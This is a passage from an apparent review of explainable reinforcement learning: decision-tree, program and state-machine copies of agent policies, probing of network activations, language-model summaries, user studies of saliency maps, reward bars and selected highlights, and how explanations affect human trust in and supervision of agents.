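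Trees were more readable than small networks when measured by computing time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong. None of the copies could solve Seaquest, a game in which 180 numbers describe each state. These results undermine the general claim that trees are readable and networks are not. But a computer's running time is only a rough guide to human effort, and Kohler and colleagues did not test any human readers themselves.

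### Programs and rules

A program can compute quantities, such as the sum of recent sensor readings, that a tree could only approximate with many branches. Neurally Directed Program Search searches for policies written in a small language designed for the task. It generates candidate programs, adjusts their constants until they imitate a trained network, picks the one with the highest return, and improves it through small changes.

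*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) shows a program of this kind for the racing game TORCS. The program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. It then multiplies the current error by 3.97, the sum of recent errors by 0.01 and the latest change in engine speed by 48.79. A reader can easily see that there are two cases, but needs some knowledge of control engineering to judge what the constants do.

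Earlier researchers had found that such programs drove more slowly than networks on the training tracks but could also finish new tracks, where the networks crashed. They took this as an advantage of programs. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they were slow, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed:

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
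|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 |

About three quarters of the cautious networks that had learned G-Track-1 could also finish G-Track-2, and all those that had learned Aalborg could finish Ruudskogen. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. Since a network can also cope with new tracks, a policy's readability is not evidence that it will be more reliable in new situations.

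Rules are easier to read than programs because each can be understood on its own. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) extracted rules from agents that cross a small grid with lava. The agents receive an image of the whole grid, but the rules refer only to six squares around and ahead of the agent. The rules predicted with 80% accuracy whether an agent would turn or go forward, and with 84% accuracy whether it would turn left or right.

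The accuracy of individual rules varied much more. The agents followed the rule "turn if there is lava ahead" 99% of the time, but they followed "turn if there is a wall ahead" only 58% of the time and tried to drive into the wall in the other 42% of cases. A reader who saw the rules without these figures would probably assume that the agents avoid walls. Even the 1% of exceptions to the lava rule matters, because stepping into lava ends the episode. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that developers could prevent these mistakes by imposing such rules on the agent, in which case the rules would control its behaviour instead of describing it.

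### State machines for agents with memory

Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers forward from step to step as a memory. A tree that uses only the present observation can't fully copy such an agent, but a finite-state machine can, because it has a fixed set of memory states, each with its own action, and a table showing which state comes next after each observation. For example, if a robot kept waiting when its sensor briefly lost sight of a person, its machine would have a "waiting" state and would stay in it after a single reading that showed no person.

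Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract finite-state machines from trained agents. They first train two small networks, one for the agent's memory and one for its observations, to compress each input into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and then reconstruct the original as closely as possible. They insert these networks into the agent and, if its score drops, retrain it to match its former action probabilities. Finally, they run the agent, list every code that appears, and use a standard algorithm to merge interchangeable states.

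For one Pong agent, this reduced 373 memory states to 3 and 372 observations to 10, and the agent still had a perfect score. Each observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state was, so the researchers concluded that the agent did not need its memory. In Bowling, all the observations merged into one, so the agent ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves.

The copy did less well on Breakout, where the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the copy failed to do this. The compression had reproduced this situation badly because it is rare, yet about half the score depended on it.

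Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to understand because a single state could cover scenes in which a human sees nothing in common. They kept the full machine and simplified only the diagram, for instance by replacing a long chain of states with one arrow. The diagram still shows the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

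In one Pong machine, the only decision point depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. This difference seemed to have no strategic value, so the researchers removed branches and kept each change that did not reduce the score. In all seven Atari games tested, they could remove every decision point. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none, and its score stayed at 1,820.

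Pong therefore has two readable descriptions that both achieve a perfect score. In one, the agent reacts to the screen without using memory, while in the other it plays a memorised sequence without using the screen. Both work because these versions of the games have no randomness, so the same moves always produce the same screens. The pruned machine shows that the game can be won without using the screen, but the original agent did respond to it, though only in ways that didn't affect its score. Changing the game during play would be a better test of what the agent relies on.

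The machines are harder to simplify when chance plays a part. In LunarLander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from another. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly used different states, so no compact machine emerged. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two ways to build a machine whose decisions match a recurrent network's on sampled runs, so that software can verify the result. The match covers only situations like those in the sample, a weakness that also appeared in Breakout.

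### Looking inside the network

A copy can choose the same actions as a network without computing them the same way. To learn how the network itself works, researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues investigated whether an agent that plays Sokoban had learned to plan, even though nobody had built a planning procedure into its recurrent network. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level impossible.

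Linear probes are simple formulas trained to predict a property from the agent's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes succeeded, so the activations contained information about moves the agent had not yet made.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations along the directions the probes had found to encode a different route, and this could make the agent follow that route. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it were planning.

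*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traces how parts of a Sokoban network extend possible paths forwards and backwards across the board. A decision tree fitted to the same agent's moves would not show this search. A similar study of the delivery robot might train a probe on the network's activations to predict, as the robot sets off, whether it will turn back before delivering. If changing those activations made the robot turn back with a full battery, the researchers would know that the network used this information.

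Researchers have also searched networks for ideas that people don't yet have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues examined AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the network's activations for lines of play that AlphaZero chose with those for lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was useful for teaching another network and was not already typical of human games.

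Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on new positions. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice, and a player could learn to find AlphaZero's moves without thinking about them as the network does. The experiment is still unusual in showing that information from inside a network can be useful to experts.

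Neither approach fully explains the policy. A probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for, and each finding takes a lot of specialised work. Similar probes and interventions are common in research on language models.

### Summaries written by a language model

Readers need some technical knowledge to understand trees, machines and probes. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to describe the policy in ordinary English. They ran each agent for 50 episodes in a small grid world and used a rule-based program to turn every observation and action into words. They gave GPT-4 Turbo this text and a description of the task, and asked it to summarise the agent's behaviour. Because the answers varied, they generated ten summaries and chose one of medium similarity to the rest, to avoid very general or very specific ones.

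One agent had to unlock a door but could see only the squares near itself. Its summary described it as following the wall on its right, moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. A viewer might miss such a pattern in a few video clips.

To test the summaries, the researchers split six graduate students in reinforcement learning into two groups of three and gave each group different agents. The students watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points. All three students who assessed one of the agents rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls", which would be hard to establish from recordings of actions.

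These figures measure agreement with people who had seen a short video, not whether a statement holds for the agent's behaviour in general. Students and language models may also share assumptions about how a sensible agent would act. A better test would turn each statement into a rule and count how often the agent follows it, as McCarthy and colleagues did for walls and lava. For example, a summary might make the plausible claim that the robot returns to charge when its battery is low or someone blocks its way, but the recordings would show that it waits for people when its battery is high. In a user study, people preferred the summaries to video clips but were no better at identifying the agents from them.

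### Should a readable policy replace the network?

Most of the problems with copies disappear if the copy controls the agent. A decision tree that chooses the agent's actions can't misrepresent how they are chosen, and software can check it for dangerous mistakes before anyone uses it. The main objections are that readable policies perform worse and that the trees become too large to read.

The strength of the objection about performance depends on the task. The trees that Ringer and Tokic tested lost almost nothing in MountainCar and Swimmer, and Kohler and colleagues found that only fairly simple policies could solve Pong. But giving up half the reward in Walker2d would be hard to justify. McCarthy and colleagues argue that performance should come first where safety is at stake, and they prefer to keep the network and extract rules from it afterwards. This is reasonable if the network causes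 fewer accidents, but if it is only faster, a slower policy that developers can check may be safer.

Researchers have tried to solve the problem of size by dividing one large tree into several small ones. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a shield, a filter that blocks actions that are too risky. In a three-lane driving task, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it had 555 nodes. They replaced this with a 57-node tree that classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe, and further trees, averaging 45 nodes, that show which actions the shield allows. A user needs to look at only one of the further trees at a time. If the user asks why an action is blocked, the system shows how the action could lead to an accident.

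The division helps less when the original tree is already small. In one version of an aircraft-taxiing task, a 37-node tree was divided into one tree of 33 nodes and others averaging 5. These trees also explain only which actions the filter allows, not how the agent chooses among them. With a low battery and a person ahead, they might show why the robot isn't allowed to go, but not why it charges instead of waiting when both are allowed. Neither Rieder and colleagues nor Ringer and Tokic tested whether people understood their smaller trees.

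Another difficulty with readable policies is that they need readable inputs. The Pong trees relied on someone converting the screen into positions and speeds, and the lava rules relied on a hand-made description of nearby squares. In a real robot, a neural network would probably do this conversion. The tree would then be easy to read, but its first test might be whether a person is ahead, and the answer would come from a network that nobody can read.

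A readable policy, such as a decision tree, therefore makes the most sense when the inputs are few and already meaningful, as in heating control. A developer can train one and measure how much worse it performs than the network. If the gap is small, there is little reason to keep the network. If it is large, the tree can still serve as a rough guide to the network, but it shouldn't be presented as the reason for the network's decisions.

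### What a whole-policy account omits about one decision

Even an exact copy can give a poor explanation of a single decision. The robot's tree contains its choices but not the values behind them, so it can't show that charging avoids a flat battery later.

The explanation also depends on the order of the questions. Another exact tree could ask about the person first:

- person ahead: charge if the battery is low, otherwise wait
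- nobody ahead: charge if the battery is low, otherwise go

This tree makes the same choice as the original in every state. But the explanation it gives for turning back would include the person ahead as well as the low battery, even though the robot would have charged without the person. The tree with fewer leaves gives the better explanation here, but the methods for fitting trees to large networks don't guarantee the smallest tree.

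An approximate copy may be wrong about the decision someone asks about. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that summaries of a whole policy can miss the details of particular decisions. People are especially likely to ask about unusual behaviour, which is often where a simple copy fails. Before using a tree to explain a decision, a developer should at least check that the tree chooses the same action as the policy. The one-question tree that waits whenever the battery is high passes this check when the robot turns back to charge, but fails it when the robot sets off.

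## Which explanations help people understand an agent?

A decision tree can choose the same action as an agent in every state and still give its reader a wrong idea of how the agent behaves. Researchers can only find out whether readers understand the agent by testing them, which they do much less often than they propose new methods. Towers and colleagues point out that only 16 of the 74 papers in the survey by Milani and colleagues included a user study.

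Researchers can't observe a person's mental model (how they think the agent works), so they set tasks that depend on it. Participants might predict the agent's next action, describe its strategy, identify its goal, pick the better of two agents, or work with an agent. Someone with a good mental model of the delivery robot could predict that it would charge when its battery is low and the corridor is empty, even if they had never seen it in that situation.

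### Saliency maps and reward bars

An early experiment compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controlled a tank. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of the map's four quarters. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

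The control group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's Q-values changed when the researchers altered a property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy. A third group saw reward bars, which split the Q-value of each action by type of reward, and a fourth saw both. Everyone predicted each decision before seeing it or any explanation of it, so the predictions tested whether earlier explanations helped in a new situation. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for correct ideas.

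Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005; the usual threshold for significance is p < 0.05). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not, and found a significant advantage for those who did (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). However, both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they don't show that reward bars would be enough on their own.

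People learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All 8 who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen them. The agent's Q-values predicted heavy penalties for attacking its allies, although it never seemed to attack one when it had another choice. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its allies, and its Q-values still included those penalties. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps. But this is weak evidence, because about half of all participants had seen them.

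The prediction results were much less encouraging. No group predicted consistently better than the others, and none improved over the session. At four of the decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. At others, the agent's choice was counter-intuitive and most people in every group got it wrong. For example, 77% of participants failed to predict that the agent would attack an enemy fort instead of the tank that was threatening an ally.

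For three decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one of these, a participant in the control group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. Seeing both explanations slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from maps alone and bars alone. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Explanations that improved people's descriptions at the end of a two-hour session could therefore hinder them when they had limited time to decide.

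Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, also found that saliency maps did not improve prediction overall. Their 40 participants watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each stopping just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw three maps in which each object's brightness showed how it affected the agent's Q-value. The group with maps correctly predicted 58.0% of the moves and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

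The maps replaced the screenshots, so people who saw maps had less information about the walls and what each object was. An experiment that added maps to screenshots might have found a benefit. The results also differed greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. In one scene, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might, but 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. In another scene, the screenshot group did better. A map is probably most useful when the agent values something differently from a person, but the viewer can't tell in advance when that will happen.

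### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues explained every decision in a short game. When an agent makes thousands of decisions, people can review only some of them, and which ones they see can matter more than the explanations shown with them. HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments where the agent's Q-values differ most between actions, did well in two early experiments by Amir and Amir, with 40 and 48 participants. People who watched its summaries were better at picking the stronger of two Pacman agents than people who watched randomly chosen moments.

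Huber and colleagues repeated this comparison with neural-network agents and added saliency maps. They trained one Pacman agent on the normal score, one on rewards for eating power pills only, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Their 133 participants watched five short scenes of each agent, either random or selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids similar scenes. Half saw the scenes with a saliency map overlaid in green.

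For each agent, participants first selected up to three objects they thought were most important to its strategy. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the one with the higher score.

| | Random scenes | Random scenes with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for selecting important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
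| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly improved the selection of objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). In the comparison of agents, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, its advantage was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). Saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. They may have helped people choose between agents when the scenes were random (p = 0.062) and write better descriptions of the agents' strategies when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the scenes (p = 0.088). But with this many comparisons, one or two results near the threshold could easily be due to chance.

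Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. When they explained their answers about objects, fewer than one in three mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did so when they compared agents. Highlighting that changes during a video is also hard to follow. In pilot tests, a few people misread the maps and thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, when it had not yet learned what was important. Among the 17 participants with AI training, those who saw the maps were better at comparing agents than those who didn't, but each group had only four or five of these people.

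The three agents differed only in their rewards, which made the test harder for saliency maps. The maps showed that all three mostly used the area around Pacman, but not whether an agent was heading for power pills or avoiding ghosts. People could see that from well-chosen scenes. Huber and colleagues conclude that saliency maps help people understand what an agent pays attention to, while summaries help them understand its intentions. They suggest that the benefit of saliency maps might be clearer with agents that differ in some other way.

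### Identifying an agent's priorities

Reward bars explain more directly what an agent is trying to achieve. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues combined them with HIGHLIGHTS. They ran one experiment on a motorway driving game with 127 participants and another on Pacman with 159. For each game, they trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants compared two types of reward at a time and said which one the agent preferred, if either.

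Each participant saw either random moments or moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without reward bars. The bars significantly improved participants' answers in both games, however the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only for participants who had no reward bars. Overall, combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars was no better than showing reward bars with random moments.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helps when an agent's priorities are close together. They give two examples:

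| Share of correct answers | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS | Random moments with bars | HIGHLIGHTS with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that prefers speed | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent that prefers blue ghosts | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These figures give only limited support for the suggestion. The combination did best for the driver, but its margin of error (41% to 69%) overlaps the one for bars and random moments (34% to 54%). For the Pacman agent, HIGHLIGHTS without bars did practically as well as the combination, so the bars seem to have added nothing. The agents were also chosen for discussion after the overall result had shown no benefit.

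The bars may also have made the task too easy, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. A participant asked whether the agent prefers normal pills or power pills can look for the taller bar. This helps anyone who needs to know an agent's priorities, but it doesn't show that the participant could predict how the agent will behave.

Towers and colleagues also asked people to identify goals, but none of their explanations split the reward by type. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, one each to eat dots, to eat power pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of their 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. They chose from the four goals each time, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

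| Explanation | Medium | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did after a similar observation | Video | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | Text and graph | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action | Text | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | Image | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the videos. Even so, they identified the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time and often confused it with the agent that ate power pills and ghosts, which they identified 69.3% of the time.

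The result for expected rewards depends heavily on one goal. Participants recognised the agent that tried to lose a life in about half of cases, because it was the only one with negative rewards. They recognised the other three goals only about 30% of the time on average. The text about the next action did best for the agent that tried to survive (46.5%), but participants chose "survive" more often than any other answer, so some of these correct answers were probably guesses.

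For every goal, SARFA maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that specifically affect the chosen action, led people to a wrong answer more often than to the right one. The same method had helped chess players solve more puzzles. A map of the important pieces can be a good hint about a single move, but a map of one Pacman screen doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve over the whole game. The study asked only four questions per explanation. Several participants also said the survey or the explanations were confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised some scores.

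### Trees, programs and plain text

A description of the whole policy should make it easier to predict what an agent will do, if people can read it. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested four ways of writing the same policy for a simulated self-driving car. They started with a decision tree and converted it into a program of if-else statements, a basic text, and a simplified text with indentation.

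Their 231 online participants first watched a one-minute video of the car on a motorway. They then watched four short clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. Afterwards they answered the same questions again with one of the four explanations in front of them. Participants also said how confident they were in each prediction, and the researchers used this to calculate a score:

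score = Σ (confidence × result with explanation) − Σ (confidence × result without explanation)

Confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1, and the result is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a person gains most by changing from a confident wrong answer to a confident correct one.

People with the tree did best. While they could see the explanation, they answered an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Both the tree and the program improved the score more than the simplified text did. No group answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so practice could account for some of the improvement, but it should have affected all four groups equally.

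Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task. The tree and the program helped more, relative to the simplified text, as participants' experience of computer science increased. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but it suggests that the average advantage of trees may not apply to everyone.

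Reading a tree at leisure is also different from using it while working. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested both in the building game Minecraft, with a robot teammate that collects materials and makes parts for a house. The robot's policy consisted of decision trees with four leaves each. In one condition, the screen showed these trees and highlighted the path that led to the current action. In another, it showed only a short status text with the trees' current outputs, and in a third it showed no explanation.

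In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. Neither explanation improved their awareness of what was happening, since they could already see that on the screen. Both explanations helped them understand how the robot was making its decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their ability to predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people building the house with the robot. They classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the status text than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one, and longer still when the screen also showed how the robot inferred what they were doing.

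Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good idea of what a helpful teammate would do, so the explanations mainly distracted them. This is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers defined them only after noticing two clusters in the building times. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about complete beginners.

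The conditions were also unusually favourable to trees. Paleja and colleagues designed the robot's trees by hand, so the explanation was the policy itself, not an approximation. A tree copied from a neural network would often be much larger and sometimes wrong. If people are too busy to benefit from a correct tree with four leaves, they are unlikely to benefit from a larger one in the same situation.

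More recent work applies these tests to agents that play from images. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copy such agents into decision trees and linear formulas, then give participants selected game states and ask them to work out the agent's action from the copy. This directly tests whether people can read the policy. But the copies use 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen, and someone could follow a tree correctly without knowing what the features mean in the game.

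### Why the comparisons don't rank the levels

Explanations at different levels usually also differ in medium, so these results alone don't justify ranking videos and reward bars above saliency maps. Towers and colleagues compared a video with a still image and two texts, so the video may have succeeded because of its content, because people could watch the agent move, or both. In the experiments by Septon and colleagues, still images with reward bars led to better answers than videos without them, so video is not always the better medium.

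Tambwekar and Gombolay avoided this problem by presenting the same policy in all four of their explanations. People's predictions and ratings still differed considerably, so presentation alone can produce differences as large as those between levels. To separate the effects of content and medium, researchers would have to present the same content in several media and several kinds of content in the same medium. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) uses one task, in which participants guide a self-driving car through a city, but its written descriptions, decision trees and feature maps differ in both content and medium.

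The choice of task matters at least as much, because a researcher could determine which explanation does best by choosing the test question. Suppose one person sees the delivery robot's decision tree, another sees its reward bars, and a third sees the two scenes with the largest Q-value gaps. If the question is what the robot does with a low battery and an empty corridor, the tree gives the answer, while the scenes might suggest a wrong one because a person is ahead in both. If the question is whether avoiding collisions matters more to the robot's choice than delivering quickly, the bars give the answer and the tree doesn't. If the question is when a mistake would be most serious, the scenes are the best guide.

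Septon and colleagues asked people about an agent's priorities, and Towers and colleagues asked about its goal. These questions favour explanations that contain rewards or future behaviour over saliency maps. Saliency maps did help when Greydanus and colleagues asked people to find out whether an agent was relying on the wrong part of its input, in this case hint pixels. None of the other experiments described here included this task.

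The results suggest that people identify an agent's goals better from reward bars or examples of what it does next than from a saliency map. They also suggest that people understand strategies better from selected moments than from random ones, at least in Pacman, and predict actions better from a small decision tree than from the same policy in text, if they have time to study it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simple simulations, often Pacman, so it may not apply to agents whose situations are harder for people to recognise.

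### Ratings and performance

Asking people to rate how much an explanation helped them is easier than setting them a task. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure opinions, and that researchers too often treat them as proof that an explanation works. They want explanations to be "actionable", meaning that they change how people behave, and recommend measuring this with tasks that have a correct answer.

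In several experiments, people's opinions of an explanation didn't match how much it helped them. Participants in the study by Tambwekar and Gombolay preferred the text but made better predictions with the tree. Reward bars improved people's answers in the driving game without making them more satisfied or more confident. Counterfactual images of Pacman also improved understanding but not satisfaction. In Minecraft, people rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its trees, even though it ran the same program in every condition. The trees didn't help novices build faster, and explanations slowed the experts down.

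The strongest evidence comes from Towers and colleagues. Participants felt they understood the next-action text almost as well as the videos (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), but they identified the goal correctly only about half as often with the text. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it had the second-highest accuracy. Across the answers given with either the next-action text or the saliency maps, participants said they were confident or very confident in 408 of 800, but only about 26% of those 408 were correct, which is little better than guessing.

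Confidence was a better sign of whether people were right when the explanation was a video. With videos, 31% of unconfident answers were right, compared with 56% of confident answers and 60% of very confident ones. With the next-action text, only 21% of very confident answers were right, so users of that explanation could not tell from their confidence whether they had understood the agent.

Ratings don't always conflict with performance. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at identifying important objects and more satisfied. But a researcher who collects only ratings can't tell whether they agree with performance in that study. For example, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) report in *CausalXRL* that experts found their causal graphs useful for inspecting an agent's strategies in a war game. The graphs show how the numbers of different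 units affect one another, which may well be a helpful summary. But the experts' comments are stronger evidence that they liked the tool than that they understood the agent better.

Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings. People may refuse to use an explanation they find unpleasant or confusing, however accurate their answers would be. For example, Tambwekar and Gombolay's program improved predictions more than the simplified text but discouraged participants who couldn't program. Confidence ratings are also needed to detect overconfidence, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether people know when they are wrong.

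Objective tasks have weaknesses of their own. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but people may guess it from common sense, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. The explanation also can't mention the action without giving away the answer. Goal identification covers behaviour over a longer period, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Questions about intermediate goals, such as reaching a particular bridge, would fall between the two, but researchers have no agreed way to decide what an agent's intermediate goal is. The time people take is easy to record but varies for many reasons.

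For these reasons, Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group without an explanation. They suggest that a plain description of the next action could sometimes serve as this baseline. By that standard, the SARFA maps in the Ms. Pacman experiment didn't help, because people identified more goals from the description (28.7%) than from the maps (22.5%). The forecasts of future rewards were only six percentage points better than the description, and most of that advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life.

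A measure of performance can also miss real understanding. The first experiment by Paleja and colleagues showed that people could predict the robot's behaviour better when they watched it with its trees on the screen. But people who were busy building a house could not use that knowledge. If the researchers had measured only building times, they would have concluded that the trees were useless to novices and harmful to experts.

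## Do explanations lead people to trust the right decisions?

People who work with an agent must decide when to accept its decisions. Someone supervising the delivery robot, for example, must either let it carry on or take over. Researchers who study such choices use "trust" to mean an attitude, a behaviour, or how well that behaviour fits what the agent can do.

They measure the attitude, or reported trust, with questionnaires. A participant might rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that they trust the robot. The behaviour is reliance, which researchers measure by how often people accept an agent's advice or leave it in control. When the advice is a number, such as a dose, they can also measure partial reliance:

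influence = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If a doctor plans to give 100 units, the agent advises 200, and the doctor then gives 150, the influence is 0.5.

Calibrated trust means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only if they know which decisions are right. Suppose three people each supervise 100 of the robot's decisions, and 90 of these are right:

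| Supervisor | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | All decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Intervenes at random | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Intervenes mostly when the robot is wrong | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% |

The last two supervisors rely on the robot equally often, but only the last can tell right decisions from wrong ones. A simple measure of calibration is the share of right decisions a person accepts minus the share of wrong decisions they accept. It is 78 percentage points for the last supervisor and zero for the other two.

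More trust is therefore not always better. If an explanation led the last supervisor to accept every decision, reliance would rise to 100% and the supervisor would accept eight more mistakes. This is a real risk because the Ms. Pacman players in the study by Towers and colleagues were often confident in wrong answers. Gyevnar and Towers want explanations to help people learn when to contest an agent's decisions as well as when to trust them.

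People can also calibrate how much they trust one agent relative to another. The Breakout study with students and the Pacman study both measured whether people could pick the better agent, but a supervisor also has to know when to step in.

### Showing people a robot's critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried to help with both decisions. Nobody can check what an agent would do in every state, so they showed people only the critical states, where the loss from one random action (the gap that Jacq and colleagues also used) is above a threshold. For the delivery robot, these could be the two states with a person ahead. The researchers trained their agents to act as randomly as possible without losing much reward, so that some actions would be much more likely than others only where the choice matters.

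A user who sees the robot do something wrong in a critical state can refuse to use it. She can also look for situations missing from the critical states. If they included people but no stairs, she would know to take over near stairs.

To test how people react to such errors, the researchers first showed 72 online participants made-up sets of critical states from Pong, each with at most one error, or told them only that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action significantly lowered people's trust ratings, but a missing critical state did not. This is a problem for the method because users need to notice missing states to know when to take over. People were also too cautious. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in critical states said they would still take control in a similar one.

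The main experiment used two driving agents, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often (once every 700 and 640 time steps, respectively), but the less trained agent failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw both agents. One group saw ten critical states for each agent, selected to avoid near-duplicates, while the other groups saw random states or a minute of driving. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

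Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more likely to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). This group also rated the better agent as more trustworthy, but the difference was not significant.

This is good evidence that critical states helped people tell the agents apart. It is weaker evidence that people would intervene at the right moments, because the researchers combined the answers for all seven critical situations instead of checking whether people took over where the worse agent fails. Participants also only said what they would do and never had to take over a moving car. Those who saw critical states were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either agent, so their trust in the worse one seems to have risen too.

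### Doctors and treatment advice

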